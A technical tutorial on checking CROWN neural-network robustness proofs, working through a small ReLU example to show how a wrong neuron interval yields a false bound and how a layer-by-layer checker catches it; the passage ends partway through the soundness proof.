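# Re-checking CROWN bounds: verifying the chain of neuron intervals behind a neural network proof

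## CROWN bounds, neuron intervals and what a checker is given

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some region. A common example is proving that an image classifier's predicted label stays the same as long as no pixel of a given image changes by more than a small amount ε. The region here is a box, meaning that each input coordinate ranges over its own interval, independently of the others. The statement to prove is an inequality about a number that the network computes, such as the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival. Testing can refute the statement by finding one bad input, but it cannot prove it because a box contains more points than anyone can try.

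*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method for such proofs. CROWN encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input, whose extreme values over a box are easy to calculate. To obtain these functions, it replaces each neuron's activation function with straight lines that are correct only over a limited range of values. It therefore needs an interval for every neuron that is certain to contain the neuron's value. If one of these intervals is wrong, the linear functions may be wrong too, so the final bound is not proven.

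The verifiers that compute such bounds are large, heavily optimised programs. Instead of trusting them, one can split the work between two programs. An untrusted program, the producer, finds a bound by any method and writes down the data needed to confirm it, called the witness or, by many authors, a certificate. A much smaller program, the checker, reads the witness, redoes the necessary arithmetic, and accepts or rejects. The split is worthwhile when confirming a bound takes far less work than finding it and the checker is short enough for a person to read in full.

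### Pre-activations, ReLU and a small example

A feed-forward network alternates two steps. In the linear step, each neuron receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, written z. The neuron then applies its activation function and passes on the result, written a. The activation function throughout is ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(z, 0): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. For layer k, with weight matrix W and bias vector b,

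z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, a⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾), a⁽⁰⁾ = x.

The difficulty comes from the bend in ReLU at zero, since the linear steps combine into another linear function. Each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative has to be split into two cases, and the exact problem is NP-complete. Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on a single example for a network with 300 neurons.

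The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and three ReLU neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, z3 = a1 + a2 − 1, y = a3.

The claim to prove is that y stays below 2.1 over the whole box. If z1 and z2 are both positive, then a1 + a2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most 2. If neither is, the sum is 0. So z3 lies between −1 and 1, and the largest value of y is exactly 1, well below 2.1. A person can check these cases by hand for two neurons, but thousands of neurons produce too many cases to check, so a verifier has to use a bound that is looser than the true maximum but quick to compute.

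### Two lines in place of ReLU

Suppose that the pre-activation z of some neuron provably stays within [l, u] over the whole input box. This is the neuron interval; the literature also calls it an intermediate bound or a pre-activation bound. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is stable and ReLU is exactly linear on the interval. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses ReLU between two lines:

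αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

This pair of lines is the linear relaxation of the neuron. The upper line is the secant through (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph stays on or below the secant between those points. The lower line passes through the origin. It lies at or below z for positive z because α is at most 1, and at or below 0 for negative z because α is at least 0.

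The lower line αz is below ReLU for every z, inside the interval or not, but the secant is above ReLU only between l and u. Past u, ReLU climbs with slope 1 while the secant climbs more slowly, so ReLU overtakes it. To the left of l, the secant is negative while ReLU stays at 0. A claim that a neuron is stable also depends on the interval, since "always 0" is false for a neuron that can turn positive. These are the two ways a wrong interval leads to a false proof, as the next section explains.

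In the example, z1 has the interval [−2, 2], so the secant gives a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1. The lower line is a1 ≥ αz1, where the slope α has not yet been chosen.

The symbols changed between the 2018 paper and later work. Zhang and colleagues write a line as α(z + β), so their α and β are the slope and offset of any line, upper or lower. The letters mean something else in the names α-CROWN and β-CROWN. The original formulation permits any upper line through (l, 0) with a slope of at least u/(u − l). The secant is the tightest of these.

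### Backward substitution

With two lines for each neuron, CROWN can bound any linear expression in the network's values. This expression, called the target, may be the output or the pre-activation of an intermediate neuron. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the procedure as a recursion from the target back to the input. For an upper bound, the recursion works as follows.

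1. Write the target as a weighted sum of the activations a of the layer just before it, plus a constant.
2. Look at the sign of each coefficient. Where it is positive, replace a with its upper line. Where it is negative, replace a with its lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
3. Collect the terms. The result is a linear expression in that layer's pre-activations which is never smaller than the target.
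4. Replace every pre-activation with its weighted sum of earlier activations plus its bias. This step is exact and loses nothing.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until only the inputs are left.
6. Evaluate the expression at the corner of the box where it is largest: each input with a positive coefficient goes to its upper end, each input with a negative coefficient to its lower end.

For a lower bound, CROWN uses the opposite line for each coefficient sign from the one it uses for an upper bound, and evaluates the final expression at the opposite corner of the box. If that expression is A·x + d and the box runs from x_min to x_max, its minimum is A⁺·x_min + A⁻·x_max + d, where A⁺ keeps the positive coefficients and A⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also treat regions other than boxes. For a ball of radius ε in another norm, the corner evaluation is replaced by one that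 uses ε times the dual norm of the coefficients, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

The sign in step 2 is that of the accumulated coefficient, which can combine many paths through the network, not that of any single weight. The same neuron can therefore enter with its upper line for one target and its lower line for another. In the running example, every coefficient on a1 and a2 is positive, so the upper bound on z3 uses the secants for both. If the third neuron were a1 − a2 − 1, its upper bound would use the secant for a1 and the lower line for a2.

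Li and colleagues compare the running time of one pass to that of an ordinary gradient computation, which also works backward through the network layer by layer. Given the intervals and the slopes α, a pass only multiplies, adds and checks signs, without any search.

### Where the neuron intervals come from

Backward substitution presupposes an interval for every neuron that it passes through, and there are two common ways to get one.

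Interval bound propagation, or IBP, takes less computation. It computes each layer's intervals from the previous layer's intervals alone. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes it as a composition of bounding rules, one for each elementary function in the network. A weighted sum reaches its maximum when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. ReLU never decreases, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. A single sweep from input to output yields an interval for every neuron. The weakness of IBP is that it treats a neuron's inputs as if they could all take their worst values at once, ignoring how they depend on each other.

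The slower way is to run CROWN itself on each neuron, with that neuron's pre-activation as the target. The first hidden layer needs no relaxation, because its pre-activations are linear in the inputs. CROWN uses that layer's intervals to relax its ReLUs, then computes intervals for the second layer, and so on. A CROWN bound on a deep network therefore takes many backward substitutions, one for the lower bound and one for the upper bound of each neuron, ending with those for the output. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the running time as order kn³ for bounding layer k and order m²n³ in total. The last layer accounts for only mn³ of that, so in a deep network most of the computation goes into the intervals.

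A verifier can mix methods, computing each interval with IBP, CROWN or an exact solver, as long as the interval is true. Each interval must follow from the box and from intervals established earlier. The chain of intervals is the ordered collection of all intervals used to derive a final bound.

### The bounds in the running example

The first layer comes straight from the corners of the box. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, and the secants are

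a1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.

Adding them cancels x2 and leaves a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, so z3 ≤ x1 + 1, which is at most 2. CROWN's bound is tighter than IBP's because of this cancellation. IBP uses only the fact that a1 and a2 each lie in [0, 2], which gives z3 an upper bound of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. But a1 and a2 can't both be 2, since a1 equals 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, where a2 is 0.

For the lower end of z3 the coefficients are positive, so the lower lines apply and the slopes matter. With slopes α1 and α2,

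z3 ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2) − 1,

and the minimum over the box is −1 − 2·max(α1, α2). Setting both slopes to 0 gives z3 ≥ −1, which is the true minimum. Setting both to 1 gives only z3 ≥ −3. The CROWN interval for z3 is therefore [−1, 2] with slopes of 0, and this is the interval that the example uses from here on.

The original CROWN rule would have chosen the slope of 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the lower line and ReLU. On the interval [−2, 2], every slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area, and the rule picks 1. The result is [−3, 2], whose lower end is worse than the −1 from IBP, so CROWN with a fixed slope rule does not always beat IBP on both ends. A verifier that has proved [−3, 2] with CROWN and [−1, 3] with IBP can keep the better end of each, which gives [−1, 2] again.

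The last step bounds y = a3. With the interval [−1, 2] for z3, the secant is a3 ≤ 2(z3 + 1)/3. Substituting z3 ≤ x1 + 1 gives y ≤ 2(x1 + 2)/3, which is 2 at x1 = 1, so y stays below 2.1 as claimed. With the IBP interval [−1, 3], the secant is a3 ≤ 3(z3 + 1)/4, and the same substitution gives y ≤ 3(x1 + 2)/4, which is 2.25 at x1 = 1.

| Quantity | How it is bounded | Result over the box |
|---|---|---|
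| z1 and z2 | corners of the box | [−2, 2] each |
| z3 | IBP | [−1, 3] |
| z3 | CROWN with α1 = α2 = 0 | [−1, 2] |
| z3 | exact case analysis | [−1, 1] |
| y | secant over [−1, 3] | y ≤ 2.25 |
| y | secant over [−1, 2] | y ≤ 2 |
| y | exact case analysis | y ≤ 1 |

A bound of 2.25 neither proves nor refutes the claim. Boetius and colleagues call a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for every network in finite time. IBP and CROWN on their own are sound but not complete.

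The example is artificial because it doesn't need the secant. Its output y is the ReLU of a single neuron, and ReLU never decreases, so z3 ≤ 2 already implies y ≤ 2. This shortcut fails when an output combines several neurons with weights of both signs, as outputs do in practice, so the example includes the secant that larger networks need.

### Optimised slopes, branching and the line of descent

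CROWN was based on Fast-Lin, a method for ReLU networks that gave the upper and lower lines the same slope, u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues let the lower slope vary and extended the method to activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. On ReLU networks with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN could certify perturbations 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin could. In 2019 Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly, a backward method from the same family. In 2020 the auto_LiRPA library extended the procedure from plain layered networks to general computation graphs, which cover residual connections and Transformers.

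α-CROWN treats the slopes of the lower lines as free parameters and tunes them by gradient steps. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed it and presented it at a conference in 2021. Every slope between 0 and 1 yields a correct bound, so the optimiser may stop at any moment without endangering soundness. (Their printed formula takes a minimum over α for the lower bound. The tightest lower bound is the maximum.) The gain is larger than it may look, because the slopes act on the neuron intervals as well as on the output. Better slopes in early layers narrow the intervals of later neurons, narrower intervals bring the secants closer to ReLU, and the output bound improves in turn. A linear program built on fixed intervals cannot exploit this, and Xu and colleagues show a case in which optimised slopes overtake such a program over the course of 200 iterations.

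β-CROWN, also from 2021, runs CROWN inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits a hard problem into easier cases, and uses multipliers β to bring the constraints of each case into the bound.

The α,β-CROWN verifier combines all of this with cutting planes and, for smaller networks, mixed integer programming. It won both tracks of the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 2344.0 points in the regular track, ahead of Vibecheck at 2278.6, and 600.0 against 574.0 in the extended track. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

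### What the checker receives

The competition also shows why proofs need checking even when a tool has a good record. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, finding counterexamples for 1,182 and reporting proofs for the other 1,982. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable test for a reported proof. The correct answer is generally unknown in advance, so when two tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds an input that refutes it.

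Verifiers do make errors. In the regular track, Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, in a category that also covers missing counterexamples. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark exists because verifiers, like other software, "may contain bugs"; its designer built 100 instances with known answers to expose them. Such tests can reveal a faulty verifier, but they do not certify any particular answer on a new network. The organisers name proofs for verified properties as a longer-term requirement for entrants.

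A checker for CROWN bounds is given the network's weights and biases, the input box and the claim. These come from whoever wants the answer, and the checker takes them as given. It also receives a witness from the producer, which it should not trust. The witness must contain at least the neuron intervals and the slopes α that the producer chose. The checker can then replay each bound, which means recomputing it once from the recorded slopes without searching for them again.

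For the claim that y stays below 2.1, the witness contains the intervals [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 2] for z1, z2 and z3, and the slopes α1 = α2 = 0 for the lower end of z3. The checker only has to confirm that the slopes lie between 0 and 1. Within that range, a badly chosen slope can make a bound too weak to support the claim, but it cannot make the bound false. The intervals are statements about the network, so the checker has to derive them before it draws a secant through their endpoints. It first derives the intervals for z1 and z2 from the box, then uses those to derive the interval for z3, and then bounds y.

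## How one wrong neuron interval produces a false proof

Replacing a neuron's ReLU with a line is a valid proof step only if the line stays on the correct side of ReLU for every value the neuron can receive. A wrong neuron interval breaks this condition for some lines but not others.

### Where each ReLU line is valid

Take an unstable neuron with the claimed interval [l, u], where l < 0 < u, and write s(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l) for its secant. Subtracting ReLU from the secant on each side of zero gives

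s(z) − ReLU(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l) for z ≤ 0,

s(z) − ReLU(z) = −l(u − z)/(u − l) for z ≥ 0.

Because u, −l and u − l are all positive, the first difference is non-negative exactly when z ≥ l, and the second exactly when z ≤ u. So the secant is on or above ReLU if and only if z lies in [l, u]. The same formulas give the error outside the interval. For example, if z exceeds u by t, the secant is too low by −l·t/(u − l).

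The lower line αz has no such restriction: with α between 0 and 1, it is valid for every z.

When the verifier treats a neuron as stable, it replaces ReLU with an equation. For an "always on" neuron, the equation is a = z, which combines a ≥ z, true of any ReLU, with a ≤ z, which is false whenever z is negative. For an "always off" neuron, the equation is a = 0, which combines a ≥ 0, also true of any ReLU, with a ≤ 0, which is false whenever z is positive.

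| Claim about the neuron | Upper line | Valid for | Lower line | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unstable, l < 0 < u | secant | l ≤ z ≤ u | αz | every z |
| always on, l ≥ 0 | z | z ≥ 0 | z | every z |
| always off, u ≤ 0 | 0 | z ≤ 0 | 0 | every z |

So for ReLU, only the upper lines depend on the intervals. The usual definitions don't make this distinction. Zhang and colleagues require the two lines to enclose the activation function only on [l, u], and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses the same condition. That is enough for computing bounds, but someone writing a checker also needs to know which lines stay valid if an interval is wrong.

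For positive z, the secant stays at or above ReLU only while z ≤ u, which is easy to overlook. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) prove the lines valid case by case. For positive z, they justify the secant by saying that its slope is at least 1. The slope is u/(u − l), which is less than 1 because l is negative. If it were at least 1, the secant would stay above ReLU for all positive z, even those above u. Their inequality is still correct because that part of the proof considers only inputs that keep z inside the interval, where z ≤ u.

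### A false witness for the running example

In the running example, z3 = a1 + a2 − 1 really ranges over [−1, 1], and CROWN proves the wider interval [−1, 2]. Suppose that a producer writes [−1, 0.2] in the witness and leaves everything else unchanged. The secant now has slope 0.2/1.2 = 1/6, so the output pass starts from

a3 ≤ (z3 + 1)/6.

The secants for a1 and a2 still give z3 ≤ x1 + 1. Substituting this gives y ≤ (x1 + 2)/6, which is 0.5 at x1 = 1. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound fails at x = (1, 0), where z1 and z2 both equal 1, so z3 = 1 and y = 1. The secant at z3 = 1 is 1/3, which is 2/3 too low.

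A checker that takes the intervals from the witness and recomputes only this last pass also gets 0.5, so it would accept the false claim that y stays below 0.6. The expression x1 + 1 reaches 2 on the box, while the upper end of z3 in the witness is 0.2. This mismatch is a warning, but the checker never compares the two numbers. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) describes the missing condition as an invariant of DeepPoly: every point the linear bounds allow must also lie inside the intervals. The layer-by-layer check in the next section makes this comparison for every neuron.

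An honest producer could write this witness by accident, since [−1, 0.2] is the correct CROWN interval for z3 on a smaller box. If each input ranges only from −0.4 to 0.4, then z1 and z2 lie in [−0.8, 0.8] and their secants give z3 ≤ x1 − 0.2, so the upper end is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues try one value of ε after another to find the largest they can certify, and they recompute all intervals each time. A program that enlarged the box from 0.4 to 1 but kept the old interval for z3 would produce the false witness above.

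The next table shows the output bound for different claimed upper ends u. For an unstable neuron with the interval [−1, u], the same output pass gives y ≤ 3u/(1 + u).

| Claimed interval for z3 | Contains the true range [−1, 1]? | Resulting bound | Status of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | no | y ≤ 0 | false |
| [−1, 0.2] | no | y ≤ 0.5 | false |
| [−1, 0.8] | no | y ≤ 4/3 | true, but unproven |
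| [−1, 2] | yes | y ≤ 2 | proven |
| [−1, 2.5] | yes | y ≤ 15/7 | valid, but looser |

The last row shows that an overly wide interval does not make the bound unsound. A secant drawn over [−1, 2.5] is at or above ReLU on [−1, 1], so the bound of 15/7, about 2.14, is correct but too weak to prove the original claim that y stays below 2.1. The checker would reject that claim, and the producer could try again with a narrower interval.

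The interval [−1, 0.8] is false, but the resulting bound happens to be true because the slack elsewhere in the calculation is larger than the error in the secant. Testing the final bound on sample inputs would therefore never reveal the false interval. The proof is still invalid, and the same interval could give a false bound for another output of the network.

A wrong lower end also makes the secant invalid as an upper bound. Over a claimed interval of [−0.5, 2], the secant is 0.8·z3 + 0.4. At x = (0, 0), where z3 is −1, the secant's value is −0.4, but the activation is 0.

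### Which intervals each bound depends on

Tracing the upper bound on y back to the box shows what a checker has to establish:

- The bound on y uses the secant for a3, so it needs l3 and u3. Its substitution for z3 uses the secants for a1 and a2, so it also needs the intervals of z1 and z2.
- The upper end u3 comes from the secants for a1 and a2, so it needs both ends of the intervals for z1 and z2.
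- The lower end l3 comes from the lower lines α1·z1 and α2·z2, so it needs only the input box and slopes between 0 and 1.
- The intervals for z1 and z2 come straight from the box.

The interval for z1 thus affects the bound on y twice, once through the secant for a1 in the output pass and once through u3. The lower end l3 is independent of the z1 interval only because a1 and a2 have positive weights in z3. If z3 were a1 − a2 − 1, its lower end would use the secant for a2, which requires the interval for z2.

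Errors travel along these dependencies. Suppose that the witness claims [−2, 0.5] for both z1 and z2, where the true range is [−2, 2]. Each secant becomes 0.2z + 0.4, and

z3 ≤ 0.2(x1 + x2) + 0.2(x1 − x2) + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4·x1 − 0.2,

which is at most 0.2. This is the false interval [−1, 0.2] again, but now it follows correctly from the claims about the first layer. A checker that derived z3 from the claimed intervals of z1 and z2 would find nothing wrong with it. The output pass then gives y ≤ (0.4·x1 + 0.8)/6, or at most 0.2, an even worse error than before. To catch it, the checker must go back to the first layer and find that x1 + x2 reaches 2.

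In a wider network, one false interval can affect every neuron in the next layer. When an unstable neuron feeds a neuron in the next layer with a nonzero weight, the verifier uses the unstable neuron's secant to compute the upper end of the later interval if the weight is positive, or the lower end if it is negative. That end therefore depends on the earlier interval. It then enters the secants of the following layer, and so on to the output. If the claimed interval is too narrow, the later intervals also tend to be too narrow. Neurons that are in fact unstable can then appear stable, so the verifier replaces them with z or 0, and the result looks like an unusually tight bound.

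Marzari and colleagues deliberately accept the risk of such errors in exchange for tighter bounds. They run random inputs through the network and take the smallest and largest values seen at each neuron as its interval. A sample can miss the true extremes but cannot go beyond them, so these intervals are never too wide and are often too narrow. In their worked example, x1 ranges over [−2, 2] and x2 over [−1, 3], and one second-layer neuron has the pre-activation

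4·ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(−3·x1 + 4·x2).

It equals 22 at the input (2, 1.5). From 10,000 samples, they report a secant with slope 0.3784 and offset 13.61, which implies an upper end of about 21.9. The secant is therefore about 0.07 too low at that input. Their lower bound on the network's output is −34.4, compared with CROWN's −42 and the exact minimum of −33. Like the bound from [−1, 0.8] above, theirs is true even though the secant used to derive it is not valid everywhere.

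They claim only a probabilistic guarantee for it. For a variant that widens each sampled interval by an estimated error, they state that the output bound is guaranteed only when all m intervals are right. If each end of an interval is wrong with probability at most p, the chance that at least one of the m intervals is wrong can be as high as 2mp.

The intervals need checking even if the verifier's rules have been proved correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves such rules correct for networks of arbitrary architecture, including DeepPoly's ReLU rule. It defines a rule as sound if, whenever the values going into an operation lie in the set claimed for them, the values coming out lie in the set that the rule computes. The secant over [−1, 0.2] satisfies this definition but still gives a wrong answer, because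 z3 = 1 is outside the claimed set and the definition only covers values inside it.

In a normal run, the verifier derives each layer's intervals from earlier ones, so correct rules produce correct intervals by induction. A witness supplies all the intervals at once as plain data, so the checker must carry out the induction itself. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for neural network proofs in the Lean theorem prover, likewise treats the output of external verifiers as certificates that still need checking.

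### Sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

For other activation functions, the lower lines usually depend on the interval too. A formula from Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, makes the difference visible. Fix a slope m for the upper line of an activation function f. The smallest offset that keeps the line mz + b above f on the interval is

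b = the maximum of f(z) − mz over l ≤ z ≤ u,

and the lower line uses the minimum instead. A line with slope m can be valid for every z only if this maximum or minimum stays finite when z ranges over all real numbers.

For ReLU, the lower line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid for every real z, so it needs no interval. No upper line is valid everywhere, because a line of slope m stays above ReLU for large positive z only if m ≥ 1, and for large negative z only if m ≤ 0. Sigmoid and tanh level off in both directions, so any line with nonzero slope eventually crosses them. Only horizontal bounds are valid everywhere, such as −1 ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 1, and they are too loose to be of much use.

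The lines that Zhang and colleagues choose for these S-shaped functions show the dependence directly. Where the interval is entirely positive, the curve bends downwards. The lower line is then the chord through the curve's two endpoints, and the upper line is a tangent. Where the interval is entirely negative, the roles are swapped. If the interval contains zero, the upper line passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point on the positive side, while the lower line passes through the right endpoint and touches it on the negative side. (If the point of contact would lie beyond the interval, they use the chord.)

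Suppose a witness gives the interval [0, 1] for a tanh neuron whose pre-activation can reach 2. The lower line is the chord 0.762z, because tanh(1) is about 0.762. At z = 2 the chord gives a lower bound of 1.52, but tanh(2) is 0.96. If the neurons of the running example used tanh with lines like these, l3 would depend on the intervals of z1 and z2 just as u3 does. Once those intervals are established, a checker can confirm a line by evaluating only a few points. Kern and colleagues show that for sigmoid and tanh, the maximum gap between the line and the curve occurs either at an end of the interval or where the curve's slope equals the line's slope m.

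Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, behaves more like ReLU. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, use one of the inputs themselves as the lower line. This needs no interval, because a maximum is never smaller than any of its inputs. For the upper line, let input i have the largest upper end u_i and input j the second largest, u_j. If l_i ≥ u_j, input i is always the maximum and the upper line is x_i. Otherwise it is

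u_j + (u_i − u_j)(x_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i).

Setting the other input to the constant 0 turns this into the ReLU secant.

The upper line contains only the variable x_i, but it is valid only if every other input stays at or below u_j. For example, if inputs p and q have claimed intervals [0, 4] and [0, 2], the upper line is p/2 + 2. If q can actually reach 3 while p is 0, the true maximum is 3, but the line gives 2. The error comes from the interval of q, even though q has no term in the line. A checker therefore can't find all the intervals it needs by looking only at the variables with nonzero coefficients.

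Some verifiers avoid max-pooling by rewriting it with ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the identity

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − l) + l,

where l is a lower bound on x2 computed beforehand. If x2 can fall below l, the two sides differ. With x1 = x2 = −3 and l = −1, the right side is −1 and the true maximum is −3. A checker given the rewritten network could confirm every ReLU line in it and still accept a false lower bound for the original one, so it must also prove the value of l used in the rewriting.

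## Checking the intervals layer by layer

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) states the CROWN bound as a lemma in which the linear function bounds the output if every pre-activation stays inside its interval. The CROWN pseudocode by Boetius and colleagues also takes the intervals as input, along with the network and the input box. A checker can use the same calculation if it first proves the intervals, starting from the input box and working through the network one layer at a time.

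### The algorithm

The checker receives a network N, a box B and a claim e ≤ t, where e is a linear expression in the network's outputs and t is a number. The witness w contains the slopes of the lower lines and an interval [l, u] for every hidden neuron.

```
CHECK(N, B, e ≤ t, w)
    reject unless the fingerprint in w matches N, B and the claim
    reject unless w has exactly one interval [l, u], with l ≤ u,
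        for every hidden neuron of N, and all slopes lie in [0, 1]
    accepted := empty
    for each hidden layer, from first to last:
        for each neuron i in the layer:
            u_new :=  UPPER( z_i, accepted)
            l_new := -UPPER(-z_i, accepted)
            reject unless l_i ≤ l_new and u_new ≤ u_i
        add the layer's intervals [l_i, u_i] from w to accepted
    accept if UPPER(e, accepted) ≤ t, otherwise reject

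UPPER(target, accepted)
    while the target contains activations:
        for each activation a_j of the latest layer in the target:
            positive coefficient: replace a_j with its upper line
            negative coefficient: replace a_j with its lower line
        replace each z_j with its weighted sum plus bias
    return the maximum of the target over B
```

UPPER substitutes backward from the target to the input. Each neuron's accepted interval [l, u] determines its upper line, which is 0 if u ≤ 0, z if l ≥ 0, and the secant otherwise. The lower line is 0, z or αz in the same cases, with α from the witness. The checker rejects if UPPER needs an upper line for a neuron that has no accepted interval. A neuron's α may differ between targets, since any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line.

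UPPER computes both ends of an interval, because the minimum of z is minus the maximum of −z. For the lower end of z3 in the running example, the target is −z3 = −a1 − a2 + 1. Both coefficients are negative, so UPPER uses the lower lines with slope 0 and returns 1, which makes the lower end −1. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) also uses one routine for both ends, but its routine computes lower bounds.

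In a program, the comparison should be written as "reject unless u_new ≤ u", not "reject if u_new > u". The two differ when the arithmetic produces NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result. Both u_new ≤ u and u_new > u are false if either value is NaN, so the "reject if" version would accept the bound.

For activation functions such as tanh, CROWN has to search for suitable lines, and a checker should not repeat that search. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves CROWN bounds to someone who is not allowed to see the network's weights. PANDA's producer finds the lines, and the checker then tests each line at no more than four points: the two ends of the interval and up to two points where the activation function has the same slope as the line.

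The chord 0.762z is a valid lower line for tanh on [0, 1]. It meets the curve at both ends, and the slopes agree at about z = ±0.534, of which only the positive point is in the interval. At that point tanh is 0.488 and the chord is 0.407, so the chord stays below the curve between the ends. If the pre-activation can reach 2, the accepted interval must include 2. The checker then rejects the line because the chord is above the curve there.

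### Binding the witness to the network, the box and the claim

The checker should use its own copies of the weights, the box and the claim for all arithmetic, and read only intervals and slopes from the witness. Suppose a producer sends the witness for the smaller box, where each input of the running example ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. This witness correctly proves y ≤ 0.2 on that box. If the checker read the box from the witness, it would accept this bound even though the user asked about inputs from −1 to 1. With the user's box, it instead computes that z1 can reach 2, above the claimed upper bound of 0.8, and rejects the witness.

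The fingerprint in the pseudocode is a hash of the network, box and claim, which the checker computes from its own copies. A mismatch gives a clearer error message than a failed comparison in layer 7, and the fingerprint ties a stored verdict to the exact network, box and claim that were checked. The check would be sound without it, because the recomputation already uses the right data.

A hash does not protect against errors made in exporting the network before the check began. George and colleagues point out that a certificate for a network with the wrong padding or attention mask is still a certificate, but for a different computation from the one intended.

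In PANDA, the checker has no copy of the weights, so the binding works differently. The input point, the radius ε, the claim and the architecture are public. Instead of the weights, the producer publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that hides the weights but prevents the producer from changing them later. The producer also commits to every intermediate value. When a value appears in more than one step, those steps must use the same commitment or come with a proof that the values are equal.

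PANDA's checker also works out from the public data which proofs it should receive. It rejects the whole submission if any item is missing, duplicated, extra, malformed or attached to the wrong index. An ordinary checker needs to be just as strict about its intervals. Suppose a witness contains two entries for z3, [−1, 2] and [−1, 0.2]. If the program compares the recomputed bound with [−1, 2] but later uses [−1, 0.2] to draw the secant, it will accept the false bound y ≤ 0.5, even though every comparison it made was correct.

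### Running the check on the example

For the honest witness, the checker recomputes exactly the intervals the producer claimed. The output pass then gives y ≤ 2, which is below 2.1, and the checker accepts.

The table shows what happens when one part of the witness changes. The claim is y ≤ 2.1 throughout.

| Change to the witness | Deciding comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | output bound 2, claim 2.1 | accept |
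| u3 = 0.2 | recomputed u3 is 2 | reject |
| u3 = 1 | recomputed u3 is 2 | reject |
| u3 = 2.5 | interval passes, but the output bound is 15/7, about 2.14 | reject |
| slopes of 1 for the lower end of z3 | recomputed l3 is −3, claimed −1 | reject |
| z1 and z2 in [−2, 0.5], z3 in [−1, 0.2] | recomputed u1 is 2 | reject |

The witness with u3 = 1 contains no false statement, since z3 does stay between −1 and 1, but the checker can't confirm this from the data it has. The upper bound it computes for z3 depends only on the secants for a1 and a2, which follow from intervals that are already exact, so no choice of slopes would bring the recomputed value below 2. Proving u3 = 1 requires a case analysis over the signs of z1 and z2, which a list of intervals and slopes can't include. A rejection therefore means that the witness doesn't prove its statements, which may still be true.

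The witness with slopes of 1 fails for a similar reason. Its intervals are correct, but those slopes give a bound too loose to prove the lower end. Changing the slopes to 0 fixes the witness.

### Why an accepted claim is true

The soundness theorem is that if CHECK accepts, then e ≤ t for every input in B. The proof is by induction over the layers. Let x be any input in B. The induction hypothesis is that every interval in the accepted set contains its neuron's value at x. The set starts empty, so the hypothesis holds initially.

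Now suppose that it holds when the checker reaches some layer, and let z be a pre-activation in that layer. UPPER starts with the target z and changes it step by step. Each step leaves the target's value at x the same or raises it:

- Replacing an activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper line can only raise the value. The line is valid because, by the hypothesis, the neuron's value at x is inside its accepted interval.
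- Replacing an activation that has a negative coefficient with its lower line can also only raise the value, because the line is at or below the activation and the coefficient reverses the inequality.
- Replacing a pre-activation with its weighted sum plus bias leaves the value unchanged.

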